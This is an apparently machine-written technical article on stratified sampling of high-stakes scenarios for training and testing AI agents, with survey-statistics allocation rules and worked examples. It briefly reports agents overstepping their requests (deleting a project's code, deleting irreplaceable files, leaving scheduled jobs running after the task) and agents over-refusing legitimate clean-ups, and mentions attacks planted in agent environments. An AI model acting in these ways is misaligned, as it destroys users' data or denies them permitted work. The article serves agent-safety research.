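# Stratified Sampling of High-Stakes Scenarios in AI Agent Training

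## Why training scenarios are sorted into groups by danger

Stratified sampling of high-stakes scenarios is a way to choose training tasks for AI agents. The developer groups tasks by the damage an agent could do in them, usually considering the kind of harm, its severity and the tools involved, and then sets how many tasks from each group to include in a round of training. The technique comes from survey statistics, where researchers divide a population into groups before sampling it so that small groups aren't left out by chance. The problem is worse in agent training because few of the tasks people give agents are ones where a mistake would do lasting damage, so an agent trained on randomly chosen tasks seldom encounters them.

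### How an agent learns from scenarios

An agent here is a language model with tools that can run commands, edit files, send email or move money. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. A surrounding program, the harness, passes the user's request to the model. The model replies with a tool call, the harness executes the call and returns the result, and the model issues the next call. This cycle may repeat hundreds of times in a session.

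In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt is scored, and training adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the industry for a newsletter of the research organisation Epoch AI, distinguish environments from tasks and note that practitioners draw the line in different places. The clearest division is to call the real or simulated setting, with its tools and state, the environment, and to call one concrete task in it a scenario. Each scenario has an instruction, a set of tools, a starting state and a way of judging the outcome.

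Suppose an agent has file, email and payment tools, and is told to "clear unnecessary files". The trainer draws a batch of scenarios that includes this one. The agent attempts each scenario several times from the same starting state, and each complete attempt is called a rollout. A grader gives every rollout a numerical reward, such as 1 if the junk is gone and everything else survives, and 0 otherwise. A learning algorithm uses the rewards to update the agent's weights, and the updated agent then attempts the next batch. Batch sizes and rollout counts vary widely. *RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026), a recipe for agent safety training, used a batch size of 32 and eight rollouts per prompt. *DAPO* (2025), a system for training mathematical reasoning, used 512 prompts and 16 responses to each.

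Both recipes build on GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), an algorithm from *DeepSeekMath* (2024) that compares each rollout only with the other rollouts of the same scenario. If $r_i$ is the reward of rollout $i$, its advantage is $A_i = (r_i - \bar{r})/s$, where $\bar{r}$ is the mean reward of those rollouts and $s$ their standard deviation. The update makes behaviour with a positive advantage more likely and behaviour with a negative advantage less likely. If six of eight rollouts spare the user's photographs and receive a reward of 1, while two delete them and receive 0, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43. Each careful rollout then has an advantage of about +0.58 and each destructive one about −1.73. If all eight delete the photographs, or all eight spare them, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The scenario then contributes nothing to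 the update, *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) adds, "however many of those rollouts were wrong".

Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, found that up to 80% of prompts gave no learning signal when they trained models to call tools, and that individual prompts gained or lost a signal as the model improved. According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026), a scenario on which the agent rarely succeeds gives a noisy update, because the update depends on the one or two rollouts that succeeded. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2–3%, or one success in 64 or 128 rollouts, before they would use a task. An agent may therefore learn little or nothing from a dangerous scenario even when its training includes one.

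### The same instruction, harmless and irreversible

How much harm an agent can do when told to "clear unnecessary files" depends on its environment. If it starts in a project folder full of build output that a single command can regenerate, the worst mistake takes a few minutes to fix. If it starts in a home directory that holds the only copy of a family's photographs, one overly broad deletion can destroy them permanently. With the payment tool, the agent could also "clear" files in paid cloud storage by cancelling the plan, after which the provider may erase the whole archive. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful behaviour in coding agents, makes nearly the same distinction between deleting generated temporary files, which a user may well want, and deleting unrelated files from the same temporary directory, which exceeds the request.

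*When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) reports that phrases such as "clean up" and "optimize storage" led computer-use agents, which operate a desktop much as a person does, to delete originals and overwrite source files. Zhong and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, a user asked the agent to delete only the files it had created, and it deleted all the project code. Among the incidents and demonstrated attacks where the researchers could tell whether recovery was possible, 31% were easy to undo, 29% took substantial effort and 40% could not be undone. People report destroyed files much more often than successful cleanups, so 40% is surely far too high an estimate for everyday use. Still, mishaps with the same file tools ranged from a quick restore to total loss.

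Severity means how bad the outcome is if the agent acts wrongly, regardless of how likely that is. It depends on the whole scenario. Developers need to consider the tools and the starting state when sorting, because sorting by the instruction's text alone would put the build folder and the photographs in the same group.

### What random drawing misses

Suppose that 1% of scenarios are high-stakes and that the trainer draws a batch of 64 at random from a large pool. Each scenario drawn has a 0.99 probability of not being high-stakes, so about 53% of batches (0.99^64) contain no high-stakes scenarios. Another 34% contain exactly one.

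The 1% figure is an assumption, but a plausible one. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides the closest measurement from real use. It analyzed 998,481 tool calls by customers' agents and found that 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, as classified by Anthropic's own model, Claude. The share of irreversible scenarios would be higher, because a scenario can contain fifty tool calls and only one needs to be irreversible. But Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is an email to a customer, and most such emails endanger nobody. The true share of high-stakes scenarios could therefore be above or below 1%, and it surely differs between a coding assistant and an agent with a company's bank details.

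Larger batches solve only part of the problem. With the 512 prompts of *DAPO*, the chance that a batch contains no high-stakes scenarios falls to about 0.6%. But if the 1% of scenarios that are high-stakes divides evenly among twenty kinds of danger, each kind has a share of 0.05% and is missing from 77% of batches of that size. A run of 1,000 batches of 64 would draw each kind about 32 times, and some of those draws would teach nothing because their rewards were identical. Panaganti, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, describe a related problem in mathematics training. They argue that when trainers sample uniformly, frequent and often easier patterns dominate the learning while errors persist in the difficult tail. They group prompts by difficulty, so their point applies to danger only by analogy,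 but the same arithmetic applies to rare prompts in both settings.

Stratification fixes the number of high-stakes scenarios in each batch instead of leaving it to chance. For example, the trainer can reserve eight of the 64 places for high-stakes scenarios and draw the other 56 from the rest. If high-stakes scenarios are assumed to make up 1% of the population, the agent then meets them 12.5 times as often as it would in that population. Some excess is hard to avoid in a batch this small, because 1% of 64 is only 0.64 of a scenario.

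### Strata, cells and the two requirements

A stratum is one of the non-overlapping groups into which the developer sorts all scenarios before sampling. Where several axes cross, each combination is a cell: "data loss, file tool, irreversible" is one, and the photographs fall into it. Two numbers describe every stratum. Its population share, written W, is the fraction of all scenarios in some reference population, ideally real use, that belongs to it. Its sampling rate, q, is the fraction of training scenarios that the developer draws from it. In the example W is 1% and q is 8/64, or 12.5%. W is a fact about the world that the developer has to estimate, whereas q is a choice. (The word "group" can mislead here, as Panaganti and colleagues point out. The group in GRPO's name is a set of rollouts of one scenario; a stratum is a set of different scenarios.)

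The strata must form a partition, meaning that every scenario belongs to exactly one stratum. If the strata cover only data loss and financial harm, a clean-up in which the agent emails a confidential file list to the wrong person fits neither, so the trainer will never draw it, whatever the sampling rates. Cancelling the storage plan causes both kinds of harm. If that scenario is in both strata, it has two chances of selection, and the shares no longer add up to 100%. Developers can settle such overlaps with a rule, such as classifying each scenario by its worst outcome, or by giving the combination its own stratum.

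Each criterion used to sort scenarios multiplies the number of groups. Five kinds of harm, three types of tool and three levels of severity give 45 groups, so a batch of 64 has room for one scenario from each group and 19 more.

### Stratified sampling or quota sampling

True stratified sampling selects items at random within each stratum, and every item has a known probability of selection. Quota sampling also fixes the number per group but leaves the choice of items to judgement. An interviewer who must find 200 women and 300 men can choose whoever looks approachable, and nobody can calculate the resulting bias.

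Most scenario sets resemble quota samples, because their builders have no register of real scenarios to draw from and instead write or generate scenarios to fill each category. Loye and colleagues chose a risk category, then a pattern of risk within it, then suitable tools, and had the language model GPT-5.1 write the instruction and the environment. Their set holds 2,000 harmful, 235 sensitive and 118 benign cases, which is not a credible estimate of what users ask. *ToolHazard* (2026) combined each of 300 ordinary tasks with six predefined attacks planted in the environment, which gave 1,800 candidates. It then removed invalid constructions and cases where the agent would never encounter the attack, leaving 1,040. The contents of such a set depend on the generator and the filter. If the generator mostly produces textbook dangers, such as deleting a folder named "irreplaceable photos", the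 agent practises only easy cases of data loss even though the quota for that category is full.

Once the set of scenarios exists, a trainer can draw at random within each stratum. This is true stratified sampling of the set, but the sample carries over any bias in how the set represents real use.

### Training the agent, training a classifier, testing

Developers sort scenarios by danger for three purposes, and results for one do not necessarily apply to another. These purposes are easy to confuse because, as Barber and Denain report, laboratories use the same environments for reinforcement learning and for benchmarking.

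When the strata are used to train the agent, as in *RUBAS*, the sampling rates shape how the agent behaves. Too many traps among the file-clearing scenarios may cause over-refusal, in which the agent abandons a legitimate clean-up because it resembles a dangerous one, and no later calculation can correct that behavior. Loye and colleagues included their benign cases partly to counter over-refusal.

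A safety classifier is a second model that monitors the agent. In *ToolSafe*, Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained one that reads the interaction history and flags unsafe tool calls before they run. Combined with a method for feeding its verdicts back to the agent, it cut harmful tool calls by 65% on average. Such a classifier is trained to judge the agent's steps, and this training doesn't change the agent's own weights. A skewed mix of training examples changes how readily the classifier flags a step, which is a different problem from making the agent itself too timid. Either model can be trained with reinforcement learning, which Mou and colleagues used for their classifier.

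Testing doesn't update the agent's weights, so heavy sampling of rare strata does no harm as long as the tester corrects for it. Suppose an agent fails 10% of high-stakes scenarios and 2% of the others. If a test contains equal numbers of both, the raw failure rate is 6%, but weighting the results by population shares of 1% and 99% gives 2.08%. The tester needs credible population shares (W) to make this correction, and must also use scenarios that the agent has not practised on, which is why *ToolHazard* keeps its 60 training environments separate from its 28 test environments.

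### Four decisions

A developer who wants to train the file-clearing agent on strata must first decide whether to sort scenarios by harm, tool, severity or something else, and how finely. The developer then sets the sampling rates. Survey statistics offers formulas for these, such as Neyman allocation, which samples each stratum in proportion to its population share times its standard deviation, but it is designed for precise measurement, not for producing a well-behaved agent. Some strata will have too few distinct scenarios to train on, so the developer has to generate more, merge strata or accept repetition. The developer must also decide how to handle dangers that the axes omit. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* describes agents that set up scheduled jobs that keep running and consuming resources after the task is over, and a scheme built around lost files and lost money has no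 stratum for this hazard. A residual stratum for scenarios that fit none of the defined categories can include such cases in the batch, provided that someone has thought to look for them.

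## Survey statistics: rules for dividing a sample among groups

Statisticians have long had rules for dividing a sample among groups, or strata. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation* traces the best-known rule to Tschuprow in 1923, although it is named after Jerzy Neyman, who published it in 1934. These rules determine how many of a fixed number of observations should come from each stratum to make the final estimate as precise as possible, so they apply most naturally to testing. Suppose a tester wants to know how often an agent acts unsafely across everything users ask of it. The tester knows each stratum's population share and can run 1,000 rollouts, one per scenario.

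### The variance of a stratified estimate

In stratum $h$ the tester runs $n_h$ rollouts and finds that a fraction $\bar{y}_h$ of them are unsafe. The estimate for the whole population weights each fraction by the stratum's population share:

$$\bar{y}_{st} = \sum_h W_h \bar{y}_h$$

Another sample of 1,000 would give a slightly different answer, and the variance describes how much such answers scatter. If single results in a stratum have standard deviation $S_h$, the average of $n_h$ independent results has variance $S_h^2/n_h$. Multiplying an average by $W_h$ multiplies its variance by $W_h^2$. Because the tester draws each stratum's sample separately, the variances add up:

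$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{y}_{st}) = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

The square root of this variance is the standard error, roughly the size of a typical error in the estimate. If each rollout is either safe or unsafe, and the stratum's true unsafe rate is $p_h$, then $S_h = \sqrt{p_h(1-p_h)}$. $S_h$ is 0.5 when the agent fails half the time, and it shrinks towards zero as failure becomes very rare or nearly certain.

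The formula leaves out the finite-population correction, a factor of $1 - n_h/N_h$ that reduces the variance when the sample includes a large share of the $N_h$ scenarios in a stratum. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) gives the full expression, in which the correction subtracts a term that doesn't depend on how the sample is divided. Leaving it out therefore doesn't change the best division, unless that division requires more scenarios than a stratum contains.

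### Neyman allocation

The tester wants the counts $n_h$ that minimise the variance while adding up to $n$. A Lagrange multiplier, $\lambda$, turns this into a problem without a constraint:

$$L = \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h} + \lambda\Big(\sum_h n_h - n\Big)$$

Setting the derivative with respect to each $n_h$ to zero gives

$$-\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h^2} + \lambda = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h = \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{\lambda}}$$

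Since the counts must sum to $n$, $\sqrt{\lambda}$ equals $\sum_g W_g S_g / n$, and the result is Neyman allocation:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h S_h}{\sum_g W_g S_g}$$

Putting these counts back into the variance formula gives the smallest variance any division can reach, $(\sum_h W_h S_h)^2/n$.

The derivative of the variance shows why the rule works. One more rollout in stratum $h$ would reduce the variance by approximately $W_h^2 S_h^2/n_h^2$. If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, the tester could gain precision by moving a rollout to the stratum with the larger reduction, so at the best division it is the same in every stratum. Morikawa and colleagues give an exact version for whole numbers, which starts with one rollout in every stratum and repeatedly adds one wherever $W_h^2 S_h^2/[n_h(n_h+1)]$ is largest. They prove that this greedy procedure is optimal at every sample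 size and point out that it is the same calculation as the Huntington–Hill method for apportioning seats in Congress.

Large strata receive more rollouts because errors there affect the total more, and strata with unpredictable outcomes receive more because each rollout there is less informative. A stratum in which the agent always fails has $S_h = 0$ and receives almost no rollouts, since a few are enough to show that it always fails. This makes sense for measurement but would be odd for training, where the spread that matters is that of the gradient, the direction in which each scenario would push the agent's weights.

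### When some rollouts cost more

High-stakes scenarios often cost more to run. The environment may need a working payment system or a realistic company mailbox, and an expert may have to judge the outcome. If a rollout in stratum $h$ costs $c_h$, the constraint becomes a budget, $\sum_h c_h n_h = C$. The same derivation then gives

$$-\frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h^2} + \lambda c_h = 0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad n_h \propto \frac{W_h S_h}{\sqrt{c_h}}$$

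The number of rollouts in a stratum falls only with the square root of the cost per rollout. If rollouts in one stratum become four times as expensive, the number of rollouts there halves and spending on them doubles, both relative to the other strata.

### One overall average, or a usable estimate in every stratum

Neyman allocation is designed only to make one overall average precise. Proportional allocation, $n_h = nW_h$, has the same purpose but doesn't require knowing $S_h$, and it gives the same result as Neyman allocation when every stratum is equally variable. Its weakness is in small strata. According to *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, it can leave an area with fewer than two observations, too few to calculate a standard error.

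Equal allocation gives each of $H$ strata $n/H$ rollouts. It suits a tester who wants a usable figure for every stratum and cares about them all equally. Statistical agencies usually want something in between, since they publish both national and regional figures. One option is to average the proportional and equal counts. Another is power allocation, which Bankier introduced in 1988:

$$n_h = n\,\frac{W_h^{a}}{\sum_g W_g^{a}}, \qquad 0 \le a \le 1$$

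A power rule makes each group's sample size proportional to its population raised to an exponent. An exponent of 1 gives proportional allocation and an exponent of 0 gives equal allocation. Molefe and Clark (2015), in *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation*, tried several rules on the 26 cantons of Switzerland, which range from 15,000 people to 1.23 million. Proportional allocation gives the largest canton 82 times as many interviews as the smallest, and the square-root rule, with an exponent of one half, gives it about nine times as many. When Molefe and Clark chose the exponent numerically, the one-parameter power rule came very close to the best allocation found by full optimisation.

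Bankier's full version also multiplies by each stratum's coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. As failures become rarer, $S_h$ falls and Neyman allocation assigns a stratum fewer rollouts, but the coefficient of variation, $\sqrt{(1-p_h)/p_h}$, rises. Estimating a failure rate of 0.5% to within a fifth of its value (one standard error) takes about 5,000 rollouts in that stratum alone, while a rate of 30% takes about 60. Rare failures therefore need more testing if the tester wants relative precision, and less if the tester wants absolute precision.

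A minimum count per stratum, or floor, is the simplest protection for small strata. The tester raises any stratum that would fall short to the minimum, then divides the remaining rollouts among the other strata by whatever rule is in use. Morikawa and colleagues recommend floors when the results will inform deployment, because a rule that optimises one average may assign too few rollouts to a small group that matters for safety.

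Testers also tend to measure several things at once. If they record both unsafe actions and over-refusals, each has its own standard deviations and so its own Neyman allocation. According to *More with Less* (2026), national statistical offices commonly take the larger count in each stratum, which inflates the budget and still doesn't guarantee adequate precision in each region. With the Bethel algorithm (1989), the designer instead sets the precision required for each estimate and a minimum count for each stratum, and the algorithm searches for the cheapest allocation that meets every requirement. Meeting these requirements is probably closer to what a safety team wants than getting the best possible estimate of one overall rate.

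### Example: 1,000 rollouts in three strata

Suppose 90% of scenarios are routine, 9% are moderate and 1% are high-stakes, and the agent acts unsafely in 1%, 10% and 30% of them respectively. The overall unsafe rate is 0.9% + 0.9% + 0.3% = 2.1%. The standard deviations $S_h$ within the strata are 0.0995, 0.3 and 0.458. Multiplying each by the stratum's share of scenarios, $W_h$, gives 0.0895, 0.0270 and 0.0046. The high-stakes stratum contributes 3.8% of their sum, 0.1211.

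| Rule | Routine | Moderate | High-stakes | Variance of overall rate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard error, high-stakes rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 900 | 90 | 10 | 1.91 | 14.5 points |
| Equal | 334 | 333 | 333 | 2.63 | 2.5 points |
| Average of the two | 616 | 212 | 172 | 1.66 | 3.5 points |
| Square-root power | 703 | 223 | 74 | 1.50 | 5.3 points |
| Neyman | 739 | 223 | 38 | 1.47 | 7.4 points |
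| Neyman, floor of 100 | 692 | 208 | 100 | 1.53 | 4.6 points |

A simple random sample of 1,000 would have a variance of 2.06 × 10⁻⁵. Proportional stratification improves on that only slightly. Equal allocation is worse than not stratifying because it gives the routine stratum 566 fewer rollouts than proportional allocation does. Sampling error in that stratum dominates the total, since $W_h^2 S_h^2$ is about 380 times as large there as in the high-stakes stratum.

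Different rules do best in the last column. Under Neyman allocation, the tester can estimate the high-stakes rate only as 30%, give or take 7.4 percentage points. Equal allocation cuts that uncertainty to 2.5 points. A compromise loses little precision in the overall rate, since raising the high-stakes count from 38 to 100 adds only about 4% to its variance. Molefe and Clark found something similar in the Swiss data. When they aimed only at good cantonal estimates, requiring at least 113 interviews in every canton worsened their measure of error by at most 4%.

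### The severity scale settles the result

The plain failure rate gives a misplaced temporary file and an emptied bank account equal weight, so few people would test an agent just to learn it. Suppose the tester instead wants to estimate average harm per scenario, and assigns a harm of 1 to an unsafe action in the routine stratum, 10 in the moderate stratum and 1,000 in the high-stakes stratum. Each rollout scores either zero or the harm value $v_h$, so the standard deviation of scores in stratum $h$ is $v_h S_h$. The products $W_h v_h S_h$ become 0.0895, 0.270 and 4.58. Neyman allocation then gives the strata 18, 55 and 927 rollouts, which raises the high-stakes share from 3.8% to about 93%.

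The true average harm in this example is 3.1 units per scenario. The original Neyman allocation, with 38 high-stakes rollouts, would estimate it with a standard error of 0.74, and the new allocation reduces that to 0.16. But the new allocation is nearly useless for estimating the plain failure rate, because with only 18 routine rollouts the standard error is about 2.1 percentage points, as large as the rate.

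If rollouts in the three groups cost 1, 4 and 25 units each, dividing by the square roots of those costs gives 0.0895, 0.135 and 0.917. The high-stakes share of rollouts falls to about 80%, but those rollouts still use 97% of the budget. A budget of 1,000 units would buy only about 48 rollouts, 39 of them high-stakes.

The shares of 3.8% and 93% are for the same agent and users, and differ only because the harm values differ. If the tester had set the highest value at 100 instead of 1,000, the high-stakes share (ignoring costs) would be 56%, and with 10,000 it would be 99%. The measured failure rate has much less influence. Halving it from 30% to 15% in the high-stakes stratum, with harm values of 1, 10 and 1,000, lowers the share only from 93% to 91%.

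So the result depends on the severity scale, which is a value judgement. Somebody has to decide how many deleted folders are as bad as one leaked medical record before statistical methods can be used to divide the sample. Using plain failure rates doesn't avoid this judgement, because it treats every unsafe action as equally bad.

*Sample size calculation for small-area estimation* (2006) requires the designer to specify priorities among areas before calculating any sample sizes. Using the same cantons and data throughout, Molefe and Clark show that these priorities can change which allocation produces less error. If every canton counts equally, proportional allocation produces 2.1 times as much error as equal allocation on their measure. If a canton's weight grows with the square of its population, proportional allocation produces about half as much error as equal allocation.

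### When the pilot contains no failures

The example assumed that the tester already knew the failure rates. In practice, the tester has to estimate $S_h$ from a pilot, a small preliminary sample, and put the estimates into Neyman's formula. This method can fail badly for rare catastrophes.

Suppose the agent's true failure rate in the high-stakes stratum is 0.5% instead of 30%. A pilot of 20 rollouts will contain no failures with probability 0.995^20, or about 90%. If it contains none, the estimated standard deviation is zero, and Neyman's formula gives the stratum no rollouts. With harm values of 1, 10 and 1,000, and the other two strata as before, the correct share is 66%. The tester would run all the remaining rollouts in the two milder strata, although 20 rollouts without a failure are consistent with a failure rate as high as 14% (the 95% upper confidence limit).

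The remaining tenth of pilots overestimate the standard deviation. One failure in 20 rollouts gives an estimate of 0.22, about three times the true value of 0.07, and more failures give an even higher estimate. So no result from a pilot of this size leads to roughly the right answer. The tester would need about 600 pilot rollouts in the stratum to have a 95% chance of seeing even one failure.

*When and How to Pilot* (Yamin, 2026) analyses the use of pilot estimates in Neyman's formula for experiments with a treatment group and a control group, and extends the analysis to stratified designs. If an outcome occurs with probability $q$, all $M$ pilot observations in a group are identical with probability $q^M + (1-q)^M$, which is never zero. When they are identical, Neyman's formula would put the whole main sample in the other group. Yamin proves that the worst-case loss from using pilot estimates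 in the formula is infinite for every finite pilot size.

The method can also do harm when no estimate is zero. Cai and Rafi (2022), in *On the Performance of the Neyman Allocation with Small Pilots*, compared it with an equal split in two-group experiments. With normally distributed outcomes and a pilot of 20, the equal split was better whenever the ratio of the two standard deviations lay between 0.70 and 1.43, because noise in the estimates outweighed the benefit of adapting to them. The problem was worse for outcomes with heavy tails. A rare failure is an extreme case of a heavy tail. Kurtosis, the usual measure, is 3 for a normal distribution and 198 for a yes-or-no outcome with a rate of 0.5%.

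Morikawa and colleagues simulated a population with five strata, in which the rarest stratum had the highest error rate, 35%, and the most common had a rate of 2%. They compared each method's mean squared error with that of a Neyman allocation based on the true standard deviations. Equal allocation's error was 1.4 to 1.5 times as large. When the standard deviations were estimated from a pilot, Neyman allocation's error was 3.8 to 38 times as large, depending on the sample size, and a step-by-step version reached 79 times. With a sparse pilot, equal allocation would have been far more accurate than Neyman's formula.

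The simplest of the three usual remedies is a floor. *Learning to Sample* (Walenz, Sintos and colleagues, 2019), which estimates counts in large databases, gives every stratum a prescribed minimum sample even when its estimated standard deviation is close to zero. Yamin objects that the tester fixes the floor before seeing any data. A high floor keeps the allocation away from the optimum even after a large pilot has established what the optimum is, and a low floor protects very little.

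A prior distribution describes what the tester believed before the pilot, and it keeps the estimated failure rate above zero even if the pilot is clean. If the tester treats every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, 20 clean rollouts give an average estimate of 1 in 22, or 4.5%. A prior based on similar strata, or on an earlier version of the agent, would be more informative. Morikawa and colleagues use priors in a procedure that repeatedly draws a plausible variance for each stratum, given the data so far, and assigns the next rollout to the stratum where it would help most if those variances were true. Draws for a stratum with few observations vary widely, so that stratum occasionally gets another rollout. In the five-stratum simulation, the procedure's error stayed within about 15% of the error achievable with known standard deviations.

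An upper bound replaces the point estimate with the highest failure rate that is still plausible after the pilot, which is 14% in this case. Walenz and colleagues warn that the most popular confidence interval for a proportion is unreliable when the outcome is very rare. Its upper limit is zero after a pilot with no failures, so the tester needs an exact interval or the more reliable Wilson interval.

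To compare these remedies in the example, suppose the pilot in the high-stakes stratum is clean, the true rate there is 0.5%, and the tester knows the other two rates exactly. A floor of 100 out of 1,000 rollouts leaves the variance of the harm estimate at 4.5 times its minimum. The uniform prior gives the stratum 85% of the rollouts, which makes the variance 1.3 times the minimum. The upper bound gives it 91%, which makes the variance 1.7 times the minimum. Equal allocation, which needs no pilot, results in about 1.5 times the minimum. The prior and the upper bound both exceed the correct share of 66%, but that is a much smaller mistake than giving the stratum no rollouts. The ranking of these remedies depends on the numbers chosen, and the floor would do much better with a lower harm value.

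Yamin proposes a more systematic use of confidence limits. The designer works out the range of standard deviations consistent with the pilot data for each group, then picks the allocation with the smallest worst-case loss over those ranges. For two groups, this means using the midpoint of each group's range in Neyman's formula. After an uninformative pilot the allocation stays close to an equal split, and as the ranges narrow it moves towards the Neyman allocation. Yamin tested the rule in simulations based on four well-known field experiments. With a pilot of 30, using the pilot estimates directly in Neyman's formula had an infinite average loss in six of nine settings, while Yamin's rule was never more than 0.09 percentage points worse than an equal split. With a pilot of 500, Yamin's rule captured 47% of the possible gain in the stratified setting, compared with 31% for using the estimates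 directly.

Yamin suggests a pilot of roughly $n^{2/3}$ observations, or about 100 out of 1,000. A pilot that size can easily miss rare catastrophes. If it is divided equally among three strata, each gets about 33 rollouts, and a stratum with a failure rate of 0.5% would show no failures 85% of the time. When catastrophes are this rare, the allocation needs a cautious rule as well as a pilot.

### Drawing boundaries on a continuous scale

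Severity is often a matter of degree. If a developer scores scenarios by the money or working hours that would be lost to a mistake, someone has to decide where "moderate" ends and "high-stakes" begins. Tore Dalenius and Joseph Hodges published the standard shortcut in 1959. The developer divides the scale into many narrow bands of equal width, counts the items in each band, and keeps a running total of the square roots of the counts from the bottom of the scale to the top. The boundaries are then placed so that each stratum covers an equal part of that total. They approximate the boundaries that minimise the variance under Neyman allocation.

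For example, suppose 1,000 scenarios fall into seven severity bands with 625, 225, 100, 36, 9, 4 and 1 scenarios, from mildest to most severe. The square roots of these counts are 25, 15, 10, 6, 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 62. For three strata, the boundaries should fall at running totals of about 20.7 and 41.3, and the nearest available totals are 25 and 40. The mildest stratum is then the first band, the middle stratum is the second, and the most severe stratum combines the other five, which contain 150 scenarios. Three groups of equal size would have put one boundary inside each of the two mildest bands.

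One drawback of the shortcut for safety work is that it puts the worst scenario in a stratum with 149 others, most of them much milder. The rule is designed to estimate an average precisely, and one scenario hardly affects an average unless its score is enormous. A developer who wants to keep catastrophes separate has to set that boundary by hand. Business surveys often do this with the largest firms, placing them in a "take-all" stratum and surveying every one. The shortcut also works best when the quantity being measured closely follows the one used for sorting, and an agent's failure rate may not rise steadily with severity.

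Walenz and colleagues place boundaries along a different variable, the predicted outcome. They examine a small sample thoroughly and use it to train a lightweight classifier, which scores every item by how likely it is to be a positive case. They then sort the items by score and search for the best boundaries and allocation together, because each depends on the other. A tester could similarly sort an agent's scenarios by predicted risk of failure and keep severity as a separate axis.

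### Two-phase sampling when the stratum is unknown

A log of real requests isn't sorted by danger, and the wording of an instruction such as "clear unnecessary files" doesn't show which stratum it belongs to. Two-phase sampling therefore classifies scenarios before testing them. In the first phase, the tester draws a large random sample of $n'$ scenarios and sorts them into strata with a quick check, perhaps by having a language model read the instruction, the tools and the starting state. The proportions in this sample estimate the population shares. In the second phase, the tester draws a smaller sample from each stratum, at the rate set by the allocation rule, and runs the resource-intensive rollouts only on those scenarios.

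Estimating the shares adds some error. If $p$ is the overall failure rate, the variance becomes approximately

$$\frac{1}{n'}\sum_h W_h (p_h - p)^2 + \sum_h \frac{W_h^2 S_h^2}{n_h}$$

In the three-stratum example, with the original high-stakes failure rate of 30%, the first sum is 0.00145. Sorting 10,000 scenarios in the first phase therefore adds only 1% to the variance under Neyman allocation, and sorting 1,000 would add about 10%. Finding enough high-stakes scenarios is the harder constraint. If 1% of scenarios are high-stakes, 10,000 sorted scenarios will contain about 100 of them, but the harm-weighted allocation requires 927, so the tester would have to sort about 93,000.

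Mozer, Pashley and Miratrix (2026), in *Stratified Sampling for Model-Assisted Estimation with Surrogate Outcomes*, apply stratified sampling to essay marking. A language model scores every essay, and people then mark a sample to correct the model's errors. They show that stratifying the sample, for example by the model's own scores, helps most when the model's average error differs between strata. They also recommend more human marking in strata where the model's errors vary most. A tester could audit an automated judge of rollouts in the same way.

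The quick check will sometimes put a scenario in the wrong stratum. This doesn't bias the estimate as long as the tester defines the strata by the check's result and keeps every scenario where the check put it. Walenz and colleagues likewise note that a poor classifier makes their estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. The loss of precision can be severe when harms are very unequal. The routine stratum holds 90% of the population and gets 18 rollouts under the harm-weighted allocation, so each rollout represents 5% of all scenarios. If one of those 18 is really a high-stakes scenario and the agent fails it, that result alone adds 50 units to an estimate of average harm whose true value is about 3.

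## Theory: what changes when the sample trains the agent

The allocation rules of survey statistics assume that sampling does not change the population. This assumption holds in testing, where running 300 rollouts in a stratum instead of 30 gives a better estimate of the same agent, but it fails in training, where the extra rollouts change the agent.

### The sampling rates become part of the goal

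Let $J_h$ be the agent's expected reward in stratum $h$. Its average reward in real use is $\sum_h W_h J_h$. A trainer who draws scenarios at rates $q_h$ and treats every scenario alike maximises something else:

$$\sum_h q_h J_h$$

(This holds for algorithms that only subtract the mean reward. It is an approximation for GRPO, because dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to scenarios whose outcomes seldom vary.)

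Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) show the same in *Representation Matters* for supervised learning, where a model learns from labelled examples. When examples are weighted by group, the model is trained for an implicit population in which each group's share is proportional to its weight times its share of the sample. Any sampling scheme therefore implies a set of priorities. In the batch that reserves eight of 64 places for high-stakes scenarios, which make up 1% of the population, each high-stakes scenario counts about 14 times as much as an ordinary one.

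The effect of the sampling rates depends on whether the agent can tell the strata apart. If it can look inside the folder and see the family photographs, it can learn to delete build output freely and to ask before touching photographs, and the rates mainly affect how fast it learns each habit. Suppose instead that it can't tell them apart, and that deleting at once earns a reward of 1 if the files are junk and 0 if they are irreplaceable, while asking the user first earns 0.8 for junk and 1 for irreplaceable files. Asking then has the higher average reward only if irreplaceable files make up more than a sixth of the training scenarios. The agent learns to delete at a rate of 1% or 12.5%, and to ask at 20%.

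A developer wants the changed objective when the rewards understate severity. If 1% of real clean-ups involve irreplaceable files, an agent that always asks will ask 99 unneeded questions for every archive it saves. Asking is worthwhile only if losing an archive is more than 99 times as bad as an unneeded question, but the rewards above make it only five times as bad. Oversampling these clean-ups at a rate of one sixth supplies exactly the missing factor, which is about 20. More generally, if the developer gives stratum $h$ a severity weight $u_h$, setting $q_h$ proportional to $W_h u_h$ makes plain training maximise severity-weighted reward over real use.

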